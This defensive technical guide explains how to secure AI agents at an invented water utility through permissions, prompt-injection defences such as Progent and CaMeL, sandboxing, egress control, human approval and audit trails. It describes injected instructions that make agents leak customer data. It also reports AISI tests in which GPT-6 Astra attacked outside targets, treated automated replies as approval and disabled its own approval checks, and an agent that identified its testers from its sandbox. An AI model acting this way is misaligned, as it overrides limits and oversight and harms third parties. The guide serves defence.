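An agent's real permissions include those of every credential it can find. The utility's coding agent runs on a computer where developers may have left keys for other systems. Staff should search that computer for keys and tokens, move them to a vault the agent cannot open, and replace any it could have read.

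### Working out what an agent needs

Staff should base an agent's permissions on its task rather than on the account it has now. The email agent's task is to read a customer's message, find that customer's record and draft a reply. Everything else is forbidden by default, so the agent cannot use a tool that the supplier adds later until someone allows it.

Allowing a tool is often too coarse, because the harm depends on its arguments, the details the agent fills in when it makes a call. Looking up one customer is routine, but looking up all of them one after another would copy the whole database. The utility writes these rules for the email agent's three main tools:

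| Tool | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Customer service inbox, last 30 days | Any other mailbox |
| Look up a customer | The record matched to the open case | Searches by name or address; lists of customers |
| Save a draft | A reply to the original sender | Added recipients; attachments; sending |

Next, staff compare the rules with what the agent does. The email agent inherited 140 permissions from the shared account. Staff give it its own account so that its activity no longer mixes with theirs, then log what it does for 90 days. It uses 9 permissions in that time, which leaves 131 (94%) as candidates for removal. Staff can remove permissions that no task could justify, such as permission to change a customer's bank details, before the 90 days are over.

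The other unused permissions need more thought. If the agent needs an action once a year, on an unpredictable date, there is about a three in four chance that it won't need it in any given 90 days. The agent at the invented utility has two such permissions. One lets it read the list of customers who depend on water for home dialysis, which matters only when the supply fails. The other lets it draft notices telling people to boil their water. If staff removed both because the count showed no use, they would discover the mistake during an emergency.

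The count of permissions in use can also include some that the agent shouldn't have. One of the 9 is for sending email, which the utility has already decided to withhold. Frequent use shows only that the agent relies on a permission. An agent might also have used one only because of an injected instruction.

The agent ends up with 8 permanent permissions. A duty manager can switch on the 2 emergency ones for 24 hours, and staff remove the remaining 130. To find permissions the agent will rarely need, staff ask the people who did the job before it, look through a full year of older records, and check the emergency plan.

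Every permission also expires after a set period, such as six months, and the agent's owner gets a warning two weeks before. But owners may renew permissions without reviewing them, for example if the customer service manager renews all 8 within a minute.

Refused calls show whether the rules fit the agent's work. Many refusals of ordinary work mean the rules are too tight, and staff may start lending the agent their own logins to get around them. If the agent has no refusals for months, the rules may be too loose, or nothing is enforcing them. Someone should read the refusals every week for the first month or two.

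### Research on enforcing the rules

Software outside the language model has to enforce the rules, because an injected instruction could make the model ignore them. Researchers have built several systems that check every tool call before it reaches the tool. Most are tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of what the agent reads contains malicious instructions. Attack success is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

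*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow the agent only to find that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent mail to the user on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, the rules allow Slack posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

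A language model that writes rules could be manipulated too, so Progent compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. New rules *P′* take effect automatically only if they allow no new tool calls, or *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, where *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow. Rules that allow any new call need approval. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, makes the comparison without a language model.

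On AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers imitated a careless user by having it approve every broader set of rules. When people reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed their approval. On ASB, a second benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and handwritten rules stopped those as well. Shi and colleagues describe task completion as maintained but present it only in charts.

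Progent is not meant to stop attacks that stay within the permissions or that only change what the agent writes. An email containing injected instructions could still make the utility's agent draft a reply telling a customer that unsafe water is fine to drink. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes when writing rules by hand, and that malicious text in a tool's results may loosen the rules during an update. Progent's comparison prevents this loosening only if whoever approves broader rules rejects the bad ones.

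AgentCap, the system with the hand-off rule, relies on people to write the rules in advance. In its banking example, a payment needs a token that lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must have checked the balance first. AgentCap also tracks where the recipient's name came from. It allows the payment if the user gave the name, but refuses it if the name appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction record the agent has read.

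With GPT-4o, AgentCap reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 45.6% to 5.1%, and with the newer GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. Suresh and Gao wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of tools and tasks, and did not change them after seeing results. This made the test fair, but operators rarely have such a complete list of tasks. Results were worse on another benchmark, InjecAgent, where 8.6% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded and task completion fell by 11.7 percentage points even without an attack. Some attacks got through because the rules did not cover a particular tool argument. In a sample policy for customer service, the rules also contradicted each other, so no agent could have used its permission to delete a customer.

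AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refused or suspicious call and shuts the agent out if the score falls below 0.3. By default the score starts at 0.8 and each such call multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row bring it to 0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27 and shut the agent out. But each normal call raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1, so after a single refusal about 79 normal calls restore the starting score. The utility's email agent makes that many in roughly 19 minutes. An attacker could therefore try one forbidden call every 20 minutes and never be shut out, so staff should also watch the total number of refusals.

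Suresh and Gao ran Progent's published code on the same attacks with GPT-4o. Without an attack, the agent completed 68% of tasks with Progent, 78% with AgentCap and about 81% with no defence. They found that Progent's model-generated rules often blocked legitimate calls because the rules did not cover the arguments used. Suresh and Gao have an interest in the comparison and ran each test only once, but *PACE* (2026), which describes another competing system, also reports that its system completed more tasks than Progent. Progent's protection may therefore reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

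A strict rule can also block legitimate actions. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the rules allowed payments only to known payees. They refused one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and task completion without an attack fell from 100% to 80%. The rules did not reduce the measured attack success, because both models already resisted every attack without them. However, the test used only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks for each condition.

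| System and model | Source of the rules | Attack success on AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | A language model, for each task; people, for general rules | 39.9% to 1.0% | About 13 points lower, in the rerun by Suresh and Gao |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | The researchers, by hand | 45.6% to 5.1% | 3.1 points lower |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | The researchers, by hand | 33.2% to 0% | 7.2 points lower |
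| *aiAuthZ*, two 2026 models, banking only | A fixed list of known payees | 0% before and after | 20 points lower |

A much simpler defence may provide much of the benefit. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the task and removes irrelevant tools, without looking at the arguments of tool calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a 6.5% attack success rate with this filter over 76 AgentDojo tasks, and no loss of completed tasks when there was no attack. However, Shi and colleagues found that agents completed fewer tasks with the filter than with Progent, so its effect on task completion is still in dispute.

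*NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policy into rules for tool calls. These rules cut attack success on the banking tasks from 46.5% to zero with one model and from 44.1% to zero with another. Injected instructions still diverted some payments to payees already on the user's list, but the benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks. On the travel tasks, one attack succeeded with both models because a rule was weaker than the written clause it was based on.

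The most demanding tests do not rely on the model to resist attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The attack still succeeded in 18 of 609 task-attack pairs (3%), in four of them because the policy had missed a dangerous combination of actions. *PACE* searched for new attack texts in 30 cases and succeeded in 21 against an undefended agent and in none against its defended agent. With so few cases, the true success rate against the defended agent could be as high as 11%.

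All these tests use simulated office work, and none involves OT. They still suggest that the utility should first remove the tools its email agent doesn't need, then restrict the arguments of those that can do harm. The agent does one narrow job, so staff can write the rules by hand, perhaps from a language model's draft. Automatically generated rules make more sense for a general assistant whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

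Where the check takes place also matters for purchased agents. Progent can run as a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, without any change to the agent, but it then misses calls to built-in tools that do not go through the proxy. Before relying on such a check, the utility should ask its email supplier whether every tool call passes through a point where a customer can set rules.

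### What NIST has left open

NIST has not yet published a guide to implementing this. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to build and document a working example with commercial products. The paper consists mostly of questions, although IT Brew describes it as detailing best practices.

An agent's identity can be permanent or last only for one task. For the utility, a permanent identity with temporary permissions works best, because the inventory and the logs need a stable name for the agent. The paper also raises the problem of applying least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Giving the agent narrow tasks makes this easier but also makes the agent less useful.

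It is harder to decide who may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. A planner might have permission to read work orders, sensor history and customer addresses separately, but a summary of all three could show which pump failure would cut off a hospital. None of the permission checks described so far would catch this, because each of the three searches is permitted.

The project would cover agents inside an organisation but not those from untrusted outside sources, such as one a customer might use to deal with the utility's portal.

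The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a NIST talk on 10 November, which still described the project as "planned" (Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). According to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. It has also begun a blog series on agent identity, and the second post was Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Operators can build on existing sign-in and token standards now, but they should avoid long contracts for products that only work with one supplier's agents.

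### Testing with calls that must fail

The permission setup is complete when forbidden calls fail. Staff should test these calls with a short script that uses the agent's own credential. Asking the agent to break a rule is not enough, because the model may refuse a call that its permissions allow, then make that call another time.

| Forbidden call | Likely cause if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| The email agent sends a message | It still has the shared account's permissions |
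| The email agent looks up a customer from another case | The tool accepts any customer number |
| The maintenance agent changes a setting on a spare controller | It still uses the manager's account |
| The maintenance agent uses a token six minutes after receiving it | The database ignores the expiry time |
| The maintenance agent uses its database token in the stores system | The stores system does not check which service the token is for |
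| A contractor asks the maintenance agent for another station's history | The database checks the agent's rights but not the user's |
| The coding agent publishes a page that no developer has approved | The approval rule exists only in the agent's instructions |

The test needs a spare controller that is not connected to any pump, because a forbidden call that succeeds on live equipment would cause the harm the test is meant to rule out. The customer records should be made up for the same reason.

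Staff should pair each forbidden call with a similar one that must succeed. If an agent may save drafts but not send messages, for example, they should test both. Otherwise an agent with a broken credential would pass every test, because all its calls would be refused. Staff should also check that each refusal appears in the logs under the agent's name, and repeat all the tests whenever a supplier changes the model, adds a tool or updates the login server.

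## Limiting data, network access and irreversible actions

An agent can pass every permission check and still leak data. In the invented utility's first setup, the email agent could read incoming mail, look up customers and send replies, all of which its job required. Suppose someone emails a question about a burst pipe, with a hidden instruction to look up a neighbour's bill and include it in the reply. The agent reads the message, finds the bill and sends it to the stranger. The permission checks allow each step because the agent's normal work uses the same kinds of tool call.

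### The three conditions for a data leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), the software developer Simon Willison explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The attack needs all three conditions, so removing any one prevents it. The table shows what removing each condition would mean for the email agent.

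| Condition removed | What the utility changes | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The agent reads only mail from colleagues | Nearly all of the agent's use, since customers are strangers | An attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account |
| Private data | The agent cannot look up customers | Help with any question about a bill | An injected instruction makes it send false or abusive replies in the utility's name |
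| Sending | The agent saves drafts and staff send them | Instant replies | Staff send a bad draft without reading it properly |

The utility removed sending, because the agent would be of little use without customers' messages or their records.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule that an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session, the period in which the model keeps what it has read. If the agent needs all three, a person must supervise it or there must be another reliable check. Meta also widens the last property to cover any change the agent can make to a system, because a hijacked agent that cannot send a message may still be able to delete a file.

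By that wider test, each of the utility's three agents started with all three properties. The maintenance agent has no mailbox, but it reads leak reports from strangers, searches sensor history and creates work orders. Outside contractors read some of those work orders, so the agent could expose data by including it in one.

An agent can also change its properties partway through a session, as long as it cannot change back. The coding agent could read package documentation on the web, then lose its internet connection and its permission to publish before it opens the portal's database.

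An agent with internet access can harm outsiders whatever data it holds. Meta is therefore too optimistic about agents without private data, such as one in a test environment, where it expects an injection to have "no meaningful impact". During a routine cyber test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

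Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excess privileges or false statements in its answers. The controls below address some of these problems, as well as leaks.

### Narrow data views

A data view shows a fixed selection from a database and hides everything else. The email agent can already open only the customer record that matches the current case, but that record may include bank details or a note about home dialysis. The utility gives the agent a view with only the customer's name, address, latest bill and open leak reports, so an injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal the hidden fields.

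What the agent can see matters even though staff approve every reply. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that approving an outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route. For example, if a draft contains a link to an outside image and the mail program loads it for a preview, the request can carry data out before anyone presses "send".

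Staff have to maintain the views and answer the questions that the agent now has to pass to them. Views usually fail when someone defines them by what they leave out. If the view shows "everything except bank details" and a supplier adds a field for dates of birth, the agent gets that too. Staff should therefore list the fields that the view includes. An unlisted field in the results the agent receives is a sign that the view has failed. Staff can also add an invented customer with a distinctive phone number to the database, and set an alert for any draft that contains the number.

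### Separate agents for untrusted text

The utility can split the email agent in two. The first agent reads the message and has no tools. It fills in a short form with a case number, a type of problem chosen from a list, and a date. The second agent sees only the form and looks up the customer. An injected instruction might make the first agent choose the wrong type of problem, but the instruction itself does not fit into any of the fields.

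Using fixed categories loses detail, because a report of both a leak and a strange taste has to go under one category. Staff may then add a comment box, which breaks the separation because a comment can contain an instruction. A new free-text field or a sudden rise in cases marked "other" suggests that the form no longer suits the work.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

A fixed form works for a narrow job but not for a general assistant. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 for general assistants. It separates an agent's control flow, meaning which steps it takes and in what order, from the untrusted data it handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with a small task: an agent has to find Bob's email address in a channel of messages and tell him about a meeting at three o'clock.

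1. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the messages without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" language model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
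4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits its history.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the organisation's policies, then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction in one of the messages to forward the whole channel to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote the program never receives the message. But the attacker may still change the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar email task and finds that an injection cannot alter the subject or the body, but the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted because it came from untrusted text.

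An attacker might therefore get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. A policy against untrusted recipients would stop the message, but it would also block the legitimate task, since Bob's real address came from the same channel. Either someone has to confirm the address, or the agent needs a trusted directory. A policy can also restrict what is sent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of blocking emails that would share a confidential document with an unauthorised person.

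Untrusted data can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the utility's program includes the instruction "send a crew tonight if the report describes a burst main", a stranger can get a crew sent out by describing one. CaMeL would treat this as correct behaviour.

### What CaMeL achieved and what it cost

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report that CaMeL has proved much more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences such as tool filters. They adapted the benchmark so that several agents share each task, and ran 949 attacks per model in each arrangement. They used CaMeL without any policies, so the results reflect only its separation of instructions from data.

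| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With protected messages between agents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the average improvement. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, already resisted almost every attack without CaMeL, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection CaMeL would add for an operator who buys a current model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero does not show it is immune, because the benchmark may not include the attacks that would work.

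Every attack that got past CaMeL exploited the boundary between two agents. In one case, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites, and one site contained an instruction to send someone a malicious link. The coordinating agent correctly treated the site's text as data, but then included it in a request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded after that.

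CaMeL makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One reason is that the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any tool output, so it can't easily adapt to unexpected results. It also needs an exact description of each tool's output, which someone has to write and keep up to date. *ToolFence* (2026), which describes a competing system, found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences.

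The drawback for an operator would be a growing number of unfinished tasks, and perhaps staff who turn to an unprotected assistant instead. The fixed form is better for the utility's email agent because it is cheaper. CaMeL makes more sense for an organisation that builds its own general-purpose agents.

### Attackers who retry and agents that ignore limits

Benchmarks mostly use fixed attacks, but a real attacker can change the wording and try again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others. An operator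 cannot tell in advance whether its own agent will face the easier or the harder kind, and an attacker can send a hundred emails at almost no cost.

Those figures are from November 2025, and newer models may do better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), published a year later, concludes that prompt injection is far from solved, even though models have almost perfect scores on some benchmarks. Attackers also use newer models, which write more complex attacks, so defences should not rely only on training the model to resist them.

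An agent can also exceed its assigned scope even when no attacker is involved. In September 2026, AISI published a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was supposed to carry out a security test. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the test by tampering with software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

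AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and says the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true if Astra behaves better in ordinary work but worse in security tests. The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often a maintenance agent would go wrong. But as in the PocketOS deletion, a clear written boundary did not reliably stop the model, which is a strong reason to enforce limits outside it.

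### Isolated execution

The coding agent runs code and installs packages, so it needs a sandbox, an environment where a bad command cannot reach anything important. Ordinary network segmentation and firewall rules can isolate an agent without a special product, Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner told IT Brew. The utility puts the portal's code and some made-up customer records in the sandbox, but no keys to other systems.

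Isolation slows developers down. They have to move finished work out of the sandbox, and tests that depend on a live service fail unless they provide a substitute for it.

A sandbox can also have an unintended security flaw. AISI built a simulated company network with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. AISI then disclosed that a misconfigured router had let an attacking model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services directly, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A four-person IT team could miss the same kind of mistake that these specialists did.

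The utility should therefore test the sandbox by running a script inside it that tries to connect to the login server, the customer database, the staff gateway and a spare controller. Every attempt must fail. Between tests, if the sandbox's address appears in another system's logs, that is a sign that the sandbox can reach systems it shouldn't.

An agent can also learn more from a sandbox than the sandbox's owners expect. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research timeline, despite initial countermeasures. Staff should remove old logs, user names and network diagrams from a sandbox before giving an agent access.

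### Egress control

Egress controls are rules about which outside addresses a system may contact. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises agencies to enforce them in the network, allow connections to specific data sources and block everything else by default, according to MeriTalk. The utility's coding agent needs to reach its model provider, one package source and the utility's code repository. If the rules allow only those connections, a hijacked agent cannot send the portal's code to an unknown server.

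The agent might still send the code to an address on the list of allowed destinations. Many organisations share the same cloud storage and code-hosting services, so a rule that allows a whole service also allows an attacker's account on it. The utility should allow only its own account where the service supports this, or route uploads through a program that checks the destination.

The main drawback is interruption, because someone has to add an address whenever a developer wants the agent to read a new documentation site. Under pressure, staff may add a very broad rule, such as one allowing every address at a large cloud provider, so a fast-growing list of exceptions is a warning sign. A firewall that has blocked nothing for weeks is also a warning sign, as is an agent with no refused calls. Staff can test the firewall by having the sandbox contact a harmless outside address that the utility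 owns but has not allowed. The connection should fail and appear in the firewall's log.

Since its agents attacked outsiders, AISI has been building new network controls that restrict when agents have internet access, and monitoring that should block malicious agents in real time, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The email agent runs on the supplier's computers, where the utility has no firewall. To control the agent's outbound connections, the utility mostly has to switch off features that contact outside addresses, such as link previews and remote images, and ask the supplier what else the agent can reach.

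### Read-only copies of OT data

The maintenance agent already works from a one-way copy of the pump readings. A firewall rule can keep the link one-way, but anyone with administrator rights can change the rule. A data diode, which physically passes signals in only one direction, is harder to defeat but costs more. The agent should not be able to write to the copy either, because engineers might act on a false reading.

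A strictly one-way link cannot confirm that data arrived, so a fault in it can go unnoticed and the utility cannot be certain that the data is current. If the copy stops updating at 2 a.m. and pump 7 fails at 4 a.m., the agent could report at 8 a.m. that the pump is running normally, based on a reading six hours old. Each reading should therefore include the time it was taken, and the search tool should show a warning if the reading is more than 15 minutes old.

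The more dangerous failure is a connection back into OT, such as a supplier's remote support link added for convenience. Any successful connection from the office network to a controller is a sign of this. Staff can test for it by trying to reach the spare controller from the computer that stores the copy.

### Which actions a person should approve

The utility can require a person's approval for the remaining useful actions that nobody can undo. The rule should name the type of action, because a spending limit alone can miss some of these actions. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the organisation to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

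The utility requires staff to approve any of the maintenance agent's work orders that take equipment out of service or commit money. If these make up 0.2% of the agent's 30,000 daily tool calls, staff receive 60 requests a day. At two minutes each, the reviews take two hours. A broader rule that covers 1% of calls would produce 300 requests and ten hours of work, too much for one person in a day.

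If the requests arrive evenly around the clock, 40 of the 60 come in outside the approver's eight-hour shift, leaving 80 minutes of requests to review each morning. A burst main at midnight can't wait until then, so the utility needs a duty manager who can approve emergency requests by phone.

US officials disagree about how much human approval of agents' actions is realistic. At an October 2026 event in Washington, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop, MeriTalk reports. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, because of cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

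Rojas is right about routine work, since the utility has far too few staff to approve every call. But a report does not help if it arrives after the agent has cut off a hospital's water, so Phogat's rule makes sense for irreversible actions. Neither official gave figures on how many mistakes approval prevents.

Suppliers are moving towards asking users for fewer approvals. In 2026, as Willison noted, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding tool Claude Code on three of its plans, which lets the tool take many steps without asking the user. An operator that relies on a supplier's approval prompts should check the approval setting after every update.

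### When approval fails

People may approve requests without reading them. Meta warns that even a design that follows its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, though it does not say how often this happens. Spending ten seconds on each of the utility's 60 daily requests would take ten minutes instead of two hours, which would tempt a busy reviewer. Very short decision times and a month without rejections are therefore warning signs.

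The approver also needs to see the details of the agent's proposed tool call, such as the pump number and the planned shutdown time, along with the leak report that led to it. If the screen shows only the agent's own summary, an injected instruction could make a harmful action sound routine.

In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An approval should therefore be a record in a separate system, tied to one tool call, and the maintenance database should reject any call without one.

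An agent must not be able to change the rule that requires approval for its actions. In one simulated case described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra enabled every available action, disabled approval for each one and then scheduled an automated job. The simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

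If an agent writes its plan in advance, as in CaMeL, software can check for a missing approval before the work begins. CaMeLoT does this with temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. The utility's rule would be

**A**[¬*stop pump* **U** *approval*].

**A** means "on every path the plan could take", ¬ means "not" and **U** means "until", so the agent must not stop the pump until it has approval. If some path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the language model to get a corrected plan before the agent makes any tool calls. CaMeLoT can reject safe plans because it treats every loop as if it may run any number of times. It also cannot check whether the approver will pay attention.

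A utility can plant mistakes to test whether approvers check requests carefully. Each working day, a colleague adds one wrong request, such as an order to stop pump 17 when the leak report is about pump 7. The database is set to refuse the planted order even if someone approves it. An approver who catches all 20 in a month could still be missing up to 14% of such mistakes, because 20 tests are too few to rule that out. If the approver misses several, the utility should first reduce the number of requests, since a reminder to be careful will not give anyone more time to read them.

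## Recording what agents do

Suppose a crew from the invented utility drives out to repair pump 17, but the leak is at pump 7. The planner may have typed the wrong number, the customer may have reported the wrong pump, the maintenance agent may have confused the two, or someone may have edited the work order later. Each cause needs a different fix, and the finished work order doesn't show which one applies, so staff need a record of how the order was produced.

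### The questions a log must answer

| Question | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The user's account, or the message that started the task | Maintenance planner |
| Which agent acted? | Agent identity, agent version, model | Maintenance agent, version 14 |
| Under whose authority? | Token number, the user it names, permitted action, expiry | Token 881: planner, draft work orders, until 09:05 |
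| What did it read? | Number and version of each record, and who wrote it | Leak report 5512, version 1, from a customer |
| Which tool did it call? | Tool, arguments, time, result or reason for refusal | Create draft; pump 7; 09:00:20 |
| What changed? | The record, with its values before and after | Work order 2093: new draft |
| Who approved it? | Approver, time, and the exact tool call approved | Maintenance manager, 10:12 |

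An agent may act on one party's request under another's authority. For example, when a customer emails about a bill, the email agent handles the request under its own permanent permissions. For delegated tasks, the log should record the token's number and terms but never the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use the token until it expired.

Logs need to identify which version of a record an agent read, because people may correct the record later. If customer service fixes the pump number in a leak report on Tuesday, the report no longer shows what the agent read on Monday. The systems also need synchronised clocks. An agent can finish a task in 20 seconds, so a database clock that runs half a minute fast would put events in the wrong order.

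### One task as a trace

A trace is a set of linked records of the steps in one task. Each record is called a span and includes the trace's number, its own number and the number of its parent, which is the span for the step that started it. The table shows an invented trace in which the maintenance agent passes part of the work to a sub-agent that searches sensor history. It leaves out most of the calls to the language model.

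| Span | Parent | Start | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:00:00 | Planner asks the agent to get pump 7 repaired | Draft work order |
| 2 | 1 | 09:00:01 | Model chooses the first tool call | A search for pump 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 09:00:03 | Search work orders | Leak report 5512 |
| 4 | 1 | 09:00:06 | Ask the sub-agent for pump 7's history, quoting the report | Summary of readings |
| 5 | 4 | 09:00:07 | Sub-agent's model chooses its tool calls | Two searches |
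| 6 | 4 | 09:00:09 | Read pump 7's history for 30 days | 720 hourly readings |
| 7 | 4 | 09:00:11 | Read the history of all 60 stations | Refused: token covers pump 7 only |
| 8 | 1 | 09:00:20 | Create a draft order to stop pump 7 on Thursday | Draft 2093 |

The maintenance manager approves the order at 10:12, long after the agent has finished. The approval system stores span 8's number with her decision so staff can match the approval to the tool call.

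The refused call, span 7, has span 4 as its parent, so the sub-agent made it. The sub-agent's input in span 4 includes the customer's report, which ends with a request for readings from every station. This suggests prompt injection but does not prove it, because the model might have widened the search without that request. Staff can check by repeating the task in a test environment, with and without the request. They should run each version several times, since a model can respond differently to the same input.

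If the sub-agent had started a new trace, staff would have found a refused call with no link to the planner or the leak report. Every request to another agent or tool therefore has to include the trace number and the parent span number. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes a convention for doing this over MCP connections with W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing these numbers between programs.

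### How the trace fits OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other monitoring data, so an operator can change monitoring products without rebuilding its logging. In May 2026 it reached the highest maturity level of its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). The project also publishes agreed names for fields, called semantic conventions, including a set for generative AI.

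OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a coding assistant's trace with an `invoke_agent` span at the top, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. In the utility's trace, spans 1 and 4 would be `invoke_agent`, spans 2 and 5 would be `chat`, and the other four would be `execute_tool`. The individual fields in the utility's trace match OpenTelemetry's less closely than the span types do.

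| Question | Field in the generative-AI conventions | What the utility must add |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The user's account |
| Which agent acted? | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Nothing |
| Under whose authority? | None | Token number, user, permitted action, expiry |
| What did it read? | `gen_ai.data_source.id`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | Record versions and authors |
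| Which tool did it call? | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The rule behind a refusal |
| What changed? | Only what the tool returned | Values before and after |
| Who approved it? | None | Approver and approved call |

The agent fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are already useful. For example, separate fields record the model that the software requested and the model that generated the response, so staff can notice when a supplier has swapped one for another.

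The most serious gap is that the standard fields do not record on whose authority an agent acts. Suppose the manager and a contractor each ask the maintenance agent for the same station's history. With the standard fields alone, the two traces would differ only in their conversation numbers and times. TinyFish, an AI company, argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs, whereas an auditor needs to know who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether the agent stayed within them. It also points out that the conventions have no field for recording a human approval or linking it to a particular action. Wang's August summary lists further operations for planning and workflows, but none for authority or approval.

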